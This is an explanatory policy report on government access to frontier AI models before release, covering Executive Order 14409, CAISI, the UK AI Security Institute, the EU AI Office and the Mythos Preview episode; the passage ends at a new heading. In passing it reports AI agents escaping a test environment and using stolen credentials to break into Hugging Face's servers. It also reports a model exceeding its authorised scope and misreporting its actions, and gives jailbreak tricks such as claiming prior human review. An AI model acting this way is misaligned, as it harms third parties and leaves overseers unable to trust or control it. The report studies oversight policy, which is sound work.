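# Government access to frontier AI models before release: what regulators should see and who should decide

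## What early government access means and how it became a policy question

Pre-deployment access is a government body's access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or to records about it, before the developer releases the model. Governments most want early access to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. British and American officials see these models early because the developers agree to it. The European Union has written a right of access into law.

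A model that leads the field in April may be ordinary by December, so anyone who promises early access to "frontier" models has to keep deciding which ones count. The US government uses a narrower category. On 2 June 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up voluntary government review of models with advanced cyber abilities. The order defines a "covered frontier model" as one that meets a classified threshold for those abilities. A frontier model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order's review.

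### From internal use to general release

Anthropic's staff were the first to use Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind much of the current argument. For several weeks they used it to look for security flaws in widely used software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). During this stage of internal use, outsiders may not know that a model exists, but it can already do harm if someone steals it or if it misbehaves on the company's computers.

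Trusted partners got access next. These are selected organisations that may use a model before everyone else, usually to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Many had already been using Mythos Preview for weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026.

The last stage is general release, when any customer can use the model. Anthropic did not plan one for Mythos Preview because it first wanted better safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class meant for general use, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI. That release came nine weeks after the announcement, so anyone outside the partner group had roughly that long to prepare, without access to the model.

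Developers are free to arrange the stages differently. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps in 2019 to give people time to study each version before the next. RUSI sees the handling of Mythos more as a consolidation of that practice than as a break with the past. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, may go straight from internal use to general release and cannot recall the model afterwards.

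When a developer gives a model to trusted partners before the public, "before release" can mean before either group has it. CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models before they are publicly available. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access earlier, for up to 30 days before the trusted partners. RUSI calls this earlier access a "preview before the preview". More than fifty other organisations had Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, so an agency whose access began a fortnight before an ordinary public launch would have received the model after they did.

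### Seeing, judging and deciding

People who argue about "government testing" often mean different things by it. Seeing a model means getting access to it or to records about it. Judging it means testing it and assessing what it can do and how dangerous that is. Deciding means having the power to allow or block its release.

A government body can see and evaluate a model without deciding who gets to use it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos Preview. The institute tested the model's hacking skills and published the scores, but Anthropic alone decided who could use the model. An agency may also want early access for its own work. A team that defends government networks can use a model to find security holes in them, much as a company would, without judging whether the public should have it.

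The strongest form of the power to decide is licensing, under which a developer may not release a model without government approval. Executive Order 14409 did not create a licensing rule, and one of its clauses bars officials from reading it as authority for one. The EU can do a good deal more than give an opinion, but it does not approve every model in advance. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, has been able to fine providers and order them to correct problems or reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

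Governments can also restrict access to a model through laws unrelated to testing. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it could not easily comply any other way. Lutnick's department also houses CAISI, whose testers cannot block a model. A developer that shows CAISI a model may therefore still be dealing with a government that can restrict it by other means.

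An argument for one of these acts does not justify the next. Someone can believe that officials should test every frontier model but would be poor judges of what the public may buy. Judging a model also takes more resources than seeing it. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. An office without enough skilled people and computing power may have a model for a month and learn little from it.

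### The forms that access can take

Access comes in several depths. In rough order, from the shallowest to the deepest, they are:

- A briefing, in which the developer's staff tell officials what the model can do and officials take most of it on trust.
- Documents, such as test results and safety plans, which officials can check for gaps and contradictions.
- Use over an interface, where testers send the model tasks and read its answers while the model stays on the developer's machines.
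- A version with reduced or removed safeguards, with which testers can find out what the model would do for someone who got past its protections.
- Source code, the software around the model, which can help testers work out how the developer built and runs it.
- The model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, with which testers can run the model on their own machines, alter it and study its inner workings.

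Governments already use or can claim most of these kinds of access. Anthropic discussed the offensive and defensive abilities of Mythos Preview with US officials. The EU AI Office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations that reach as far as source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* in May 2026 that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other parts of government may take part.

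Whether testers get a normal version of a model or one without safeguards matters more than it may seem. If a normal version refuses to help with an attack, the tester learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about whether the model could have helped. That ability matters if somebody later finds a way around the refusals.

Parameters are the most sensitive thing a developer owns, since anyone who stole a copy would have the whole model. Theft isn't a concern with open-weight models because the developer has already published the parameters. CAISI has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Any government could have assessed the model without asking Z.ai, but it would have gained access no earlier than hackers did.

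### Which government bodies are involved

Technical institutes, mainly the UK's AISI and the US centre CAISI, test models but have no power to block them. By November 2026 CAISI's official name was CAISSI. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre's task as unclassified evaluation under voluntary agreements, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

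Security agencies bring secret knowledge and their own operational needs to the same models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has a key role in the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. A top NSA official wants access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Some security agencies, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, do only defensive work.

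A regulator with legal powers, most clearly the AI Office, can demand what other bodies have to request. RUSI observes that this power makes developers reluctant to give it access, because a company may show a weakness to a tester who will help fix it but hesitate to show it to an official who can fine the company.

Sector supervisors oversee one industry, as a central bank oversees banks. They rarely have staff who can test an AI model, but they know what happens if a payment system stops. Their claim to early access rests on their responsibility for the firms they oversee. JPMorganChase was a launch partner for Mythos Preview, and a supervisor would have good reason to ask what such a bank had found and whether its competitors had the same security weaknesses. Executive Order 14409 gives the Treasury a role in designing the US review but does not name any bank supervisor.

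### How Mythos Preview changed the argument

The Biden administration founded a US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic began evaluation partnerships with it in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Britain's AISI began tracking AI models' hacking skills in 2023. These first testing arrangements were all voluntary and fairly obscure.

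American testing continued under President Trump, although for a while it looked as if it might decline. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order, which had asked developers to run safety evaluations and report on models with potential military uses. In June 2025 Lutnick turned the safety institute into CAISI, which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as a "pro-innovation" body. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

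On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company wrote that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and did not expect all of them to be careful. It therefore withheld the model from the public and gave it to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners joined Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work.

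Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) make it hard to believe that the announcement was a publicity stunt, as some observers thought. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the testers think would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-guarded one. Still, the model's skill was real, and a private company had chosen who could prepare for it.

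No government body was among the named launch partners, and governments got the model at very different times. AISI had it early. CISA, which defends the US government's civilian networks, received full access only around 10 June, two months after the announcement, according to people familiar with the matter (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). The EU waited longest of the three. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but a source there told reporters that nothing was confirmed (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). In September, ENISA was testing a successor, Mythos 5 (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The French trade site BDM counted five months of negotiations and reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Après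 cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

In fairness to Anthropic, somebody had to choose who got access. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have helped attackers as well as defenders, and if Anthropic had withheld it entirely, the flaws would have remained for the next developer's model to find. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might be better suited to such work in the medium term. But a bank or ministry that Anthropic had left out could not appeal the decision to anyone.

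By early May, weeks later, the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, and some officials wanted first access without the power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the abilities of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was no longer the only company facing such a choice. On 5 May CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Executive Order 14409 followed in June and took the first-access approach.

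Officials worked out the details of the voluntary review over the summer and decided to share them only with selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). At the end of September, Trump and the heads of the leading developers signed a further voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". It relies on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

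### Who has access in December 2026

Most present access rests on the developer's consent. The table gives the main arrangements known in early December 2026.

| Who | Access to what | By what authority | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US technical institute) | Unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, often with fewer safeguards | Voluntary agreements | NIST; Tom's Hardware |
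| NSA and other US agencies | Covered frontier models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, if the developer takes part | Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 | White House |
| CISA (US cyber defence agency) | Mythos Preview, in full since June 2026 | Developer's consent | DiMolfetta |
| AISI (UK technical institute) | Mythos Preview, early; other models for testing | Developer's consent | Stephenson Harwood; AI Security Institute |
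| AI Office (EU regulator) | Documents, and models for evaluation, on demand | EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | WSGR Data Advisor |
| ENISA (EU cybersecurity agency) | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, since September 2026 | Developer's consent | AFP; BDM |
| Glasswing partners and approved security professionals | Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work, in three tiers | Anthropic's own choice | Anthropic |

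## The case for voluntary access agreed between developers and government testers

Supporters of voluntary access want developers to let technical institutes test their models by agreement. The institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer fixes what it can and then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI welcomed this arrangement from the start. When it signed its first agreement with the US institute in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we think it's important that this happens at the national level", SC Magazine reported.

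### How an agreement works

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure models' abilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so the institute could not have gone to court if a company had withheld a model.

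CAISI's agreements of 5 May 2026 extended the arrangement to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Every major US frontier lab now takes part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), although Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

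Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies may join the tests. These evaluators regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that CAISI convenes. The agreements also provide for information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", in NIST's words, and CAISI may assess a model again after its release.

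Neither of NIST's two announcements describes what happens if the developer disagrees with a finding, and neither gives the institute a say over release. A company that thinks a finding is wrong or unimportant can launch anyway. CAISI can then try to persuade the company or warn other parts of the government. The announcements also don't specify how many days before launch a developer must hand over a model, what CAISI must keep confidential or what it may publish. Early access is of little use to a tester who gets a model two days before launch and may not talk about it afterwards. AISI also depends on developers' consent, but it was able to publish its scores for Mythos Preview.

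Developers' agreements with private evaluators show in more detail what terms the two sides can negotiate. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". The four are Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for the scope of the work, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

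Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. A government tester could benefit from the same right. If an institute reports that it found no serious problem, readers need to know how long it had access and whether the model was unrestricted or refused many of its questions.

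### Why a tester without powers may learn more

The main argument for keeping testers and regulators apart is RUSI's point that legal powers make developers reluctant to share information. A technical institute can offer a developer free help from people who know how attackers work, but a careful company lawyer would tell engineers dealing with a regulator to hand over only what the law requires.

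There is some evidence that voluntary access works. In earlier tests of Anthropic's models, the US centre found that a user could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic then patched these weaknesses. Developers' willingness to give testers models with reduced safeguards also fits the argument, since such models would embarrass the developer or do more serious damage in the wrong hands.

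There is not yet enough evidence to compare voluntary with compulsory access. The EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, which is too short a time to learn what developers hide from a body that can fine them. A regulator that can demand documents may also obtain things that no company would volunteer. The claim that testers without such powers learn more is therefore plausible for weaknesses the developer wants to fix, but much less plausible for facts that would make the developer look reckless, because a company has little reason to share those with anyone.

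The argument also assumes that a finding stays with the body that has no powers. That is doubtful for CAISI, given the Commerce Department's export-control order of June 2026. The taskforce also brings in experts from other agencies, and by November officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer worried about punishment has to consider everyone who might read the test report.

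A second argument for voluntary agreements is that they can be made and adapted quickly. CAISI announced the three new agreements four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and no legislature could have passed a testing law in that time. NIST says the agreements were drafted to be flexible enough to allow a rapid response to advances in AI. An agency may need that flexibility if a model developed after the signing requires a new kind of test or deeper access.

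The same flexibility lets a new administration change the purpose of the testing without legislative approval. The 2024 announcement was about safety risks and ways to reduce them. The 2026 announcement puts national security first and adds that the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". These aims overlap, since both cover a model that helps to build a biological weapon, but a model that deceives its users might get less attention under the 2026 aims.

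Supporters also argue that the developer knows the model best. Its engineers chose the training data, saw how earlier versions failed and may have used the finished model for weeks. They can compare it with its predecessor on the same tests. An institute with brief access to the model can't easily gain the same knowledge, especially on a budget as small as CAISI's.

This is a good reason to involve the developer's engineers, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to their employer. The people who know a product best have often spent a year trying to release it, which may bias their judgment. OpenAI itself says it uses outside assessors partly to guard against "self-confirmation". Supporters of voluntary access therefore need evidence that developers act on unfavorable findings about their own models.

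### When developers hold models back

The best recent evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had performed worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorized scope, and the other tested how it reported the actions it took during a task. The two failings are worse in combination, because a user who gets a false report may never find out that the model overstepped.

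OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, in a very competitive market, because of its own alignment tests. The US government's voluntary review might not have caught the problem, because the review focuses on cyber abilities and the problem was how the model behaved. A developer that tests for many kinds of fault can stop a model for reasons that officials have not specified.

The case is limited evidence, though. A coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so OpenAI's commercial interest partly matched the public's. The company was also under heavy scrutiny after its AI agents broke into another firm's servers that summer. And the delay was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

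Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from general release is better evidence on the first point. Paying customers would presumably have liked the model, and the people at risk were mostly third parties with insecure software. The two cases suggest that developers sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons. They don't show how often developers saw similar warnings and launched anyway, which companies have little reason to disclose.

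Many developers have also promised to withhold models under certain conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Nine, including those of all five companies that now have agreements with CAISI, set conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's policy, for example, rules out deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The other three policies, from Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA, contained no conditions for halting deployment.

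Each company writes its own policy and judges whether a model has crossed the policy's risk threshold. It can also revise the policy, and all twelve policies provide for updates. California's Senate Bill 53 makes such promises somewhat firmer by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But the law leaves much of the content to the developer, so a modest framework imposes few obligations.

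### What a developer can withhold

The obvious weakness of a voluntary agreement is that the developer can stop sharing models. It could withdraw openly, or it could hand models over later, send a less capable version, or decide that a new release is too minor to count as "major". An institute without legal powers would find it hard to object to any of these, and might not notice some of them.

Companies currently have reasons to stay in voluntary testing. Taking part signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products, according to Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck, quoted in SecureWorld. Participants also help define what the government will regard as safe AI. These incentives depend on market conditions and the government's attitude. A developer that expected a bad test result, or had fallen out with the administration, might weigh them differently.

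The government can also interrupt the sharing. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI before release, and had reversed that request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was its director for four days before the administration forced him out over his ties to Anthropic. Developers therefore have to share their most sensitive work with an office whose leadership and purpose can change within a week.

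Results may also stay private. When NIST announced the total of more than 40 evaluations, it did not name the models, summarise the findings or say whether any developer had changed or delayed a release. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published method for getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer had fixed the flaw. But as SecureWorld argues, CAISI's credibility depends on whether its assessments change what developers release and how. Outsiders can't judge that from the number of evaluations without knowing at least some of the results.

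The rules of the White House's voluntary review are also secret, and in August lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Outsiders who can see neither the rules nor the results can't tell whether a developer is cooperating fully or doing the minimum.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Testers learn a lot from a developer's employees, who know which internal results looked odd and which tests they don't trust. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can talk to outsiders.

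In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical point of contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

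OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company described a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

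The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he discussed this work with board members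 and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

The two accounts of Korbak's case could both be true. He said that the company objected to *how* he communicated with METR, and OpenAI says that the three broke rules on handling information. A company may reasonably discipline someone who gives an auditor material the auditor isn't permitted to see. But according to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the investigation while it was under way, so Korbak may have had no settled rule to follow. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would resolve this.

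For voluntary access, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, so the safest course is to say less to outsiders. METR is a private organisation, and neither side has suggested that contact with a government institute played any part. But the engineers who would brief CAISI or AISI work for the same employer and presumably have the same worries.

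OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to make disclosures to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. This protects someone who reports wrongdoing, but it is less clear that it protects someone who mentions to a visiting tester, in an ordinary technical conversation, that an evaluation seems too easy. Staff at other companies may be worse off. AIWI, a group that presses developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer at a time when xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none.

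The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was one of the four organisations in the November pilot, but the fear of narrower access was at least partly right. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the pilot offers much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

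OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad of the pilot, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but should also say clearly that it falls short of Altman's pledge (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That seems fair. Outsiders now see more of OpenAI's work than they did in the summer, but the company set the limits and could narrow its promise within about two months.

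More such arrangements are coming. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House's September accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor that depends on a developer for both its fee and its access will need unusually strong terms to publish findings the developer dislikes.

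## The case for giving security agencies the first look

Executive Order 14409 kept early access voluntary but gave the central role in the review to the NSA, an intelligence service, instead of CAISI's civilian testers. The administration reasons that some models now hack well enough to be a national security matter, so the agencies that defend the country should see them before other outsiders do.

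### What Section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design the review. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, as well as the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The text that the White House issued lays out these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
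2. The Director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the Director of CISA. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use apply to this access.
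5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30-day window ends when the partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If officials get the full 30 days and the partners then use the model for a month before the public does, officials will have had it for two months by general release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could comply with the order by handing over a model three days before its partners get it.

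Developers can decline to take part, although Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that they can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The NSA can test a model without the developer's permission if anyone can buy or download it. But the order is about unreleased models, and the NSA can hardly test one that the developer doesn't share.

*Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the final designation, not a civilian body such as NIST. The threshold is also new because it is based on a test of a model's abilities. Earlier federal rules relied on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. A developer can work out its own training compute but not its score on a test it has never seen. However, a test of abilities can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which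 a compute threshold would miss.

Section 3 ends by barring any reading of it as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But Section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic. Under Section 5, the order also creates no enforceable rights against the government. A company whose secrets leaked during a review could not sue under the order's confidentiality terms, though other laws might help it.

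### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a stricter version on 21 May. The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, had the same steps and the same clause against licensing, word for word, but gave the government up to 90 days of access. Some AI companies wanted 14 days, according to CNN reporting cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

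Trump called off the signing of the order at the last minute. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly told him the night before that companies were already cooperating and that a federal review could slow them down and help China. Sacks also feared that a voluntary framework would someday become mandatory. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke to Trump in the same hours, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), and one source called the order "just something doomers wanted". But Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign.

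The order came back within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who worked on it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told the administration that it could not put off an order forever because their models were getting more powerful. Trump decided that a 30-day window had enough industry support and signed on 2 June.

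Section 3 changed little between the draft and the final order. Apart from the number of days, the main difference is that the agencies must now consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, whereas the draft named only the director. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises the result from the opposite side to Sacks. The draft was already voluntary, and the final order has what the paper calls an "even lighter touch".

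Ninety days would have been a long time in 2026. GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview within about a month of its announcement, and Fable 5 was on general release after nine weeks. If a government had taken the full 90 days over one model, rivals could have released its equal before the partners started work. But 30 days may be too short for agencies that aren't ready. CISA got full access to Mythos Preview two months after the announcement. An agency that needs weeks to arrange accounts, secure computers and staff would use up all of a 14-day window, and most of a 30-day one, before it ran a test.

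### The argument for the NSA and for secrecy

White House spokesperson Liz Huston described the order to WIRED as a "commonsense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". Cairncross made a similar case in October, warning against overregulation and urging closer work with industry to counter China and protect critical infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). A House Republican summary of the order calls the access an "early look" that will make the government more aware of security risks.

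The best reason to give a security agency this early look is what the agency already knows. A civilian tester can measure whether a model completes a simulated attack, but the NSA can also compare the model's skills with what foreign hackers are currently doing. Suppose two models get the same score on a public test, but one is especially good at attacking a type of control system that a foreign state has already broken into. Only someone with access to the intelligence would know that this model is the more urgent problem. The agency can also warn the owners of military networks about a flaw without disclosing it publicly.

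This argument supports giving the NSA early access, but it is weaker support for letting the NSA decide which models count, because a civilian body could decide that with the NSA's advice. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want an unreleased model for reasons unrelated to the model's safety.

Officials have said much less about why the review needs secrecy. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that they cited national security and said the framework was still evolving. The argument for a classified benchmark is easy to fill in, though. Good test tasks may draw on real software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or on methods the NSA has seen foreign spies use, and publishing those would help attackers directly. Published tasks also tend to end up in training data, after which a high score may only show that the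 model has seen the answers.

A secret threshold for extra scrutiny is harder to justify than secret tasks. Attackers can already try any public model, and AISI has published its scores for Mythos Preview, so a general description of the threshold would probably add little to what they know. Publishing the exact threshold would be riskier. Attackers could look for models just below it, which would reach the public without the extra scrutiny, and a developer might tune a model to score slightly under it.

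Secrecy also weakens the review itself. Outside researchers can't tell the NSA that its test is too easy or out of date if they don't know what is in it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects more broadly to taking AI's outputs on "institutional faith". Developers have a practical complaint too, since a company can't plan a launch around a threshold it doesn't know. It can ask the government, but only once it has a model to ask about. The EU makes its criteria for sorting AI systems into risk tiers public, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out.

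A government can also use a vague standard to punish companies it dislikes. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but worried that officials could use the unclear criteria against companies "that have any sort of conflict with the administration" (AM 920 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*). The administration had already been in conflict with one frontier developer, Anthropic, which it labelled a supply chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". At present, nobody outside the process can check whether the NSA applies its threshold to every company in the same way.

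Finally, the administration argues that a short, voluntary window places little burden on companies. A developer usually spends the weeks before a launch on its own tests, and officials can run theirs at the same time. That seems right as long as the government only looks. But the window does delay other defenders. WIRED describes the government's 30 days as exclusive, so during that time a bank or software maker can't use the model to find flaws in its own software. Section 2 of the order calls for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models, but these organizations may well be the last to get it.

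### A framework that only companies have seen

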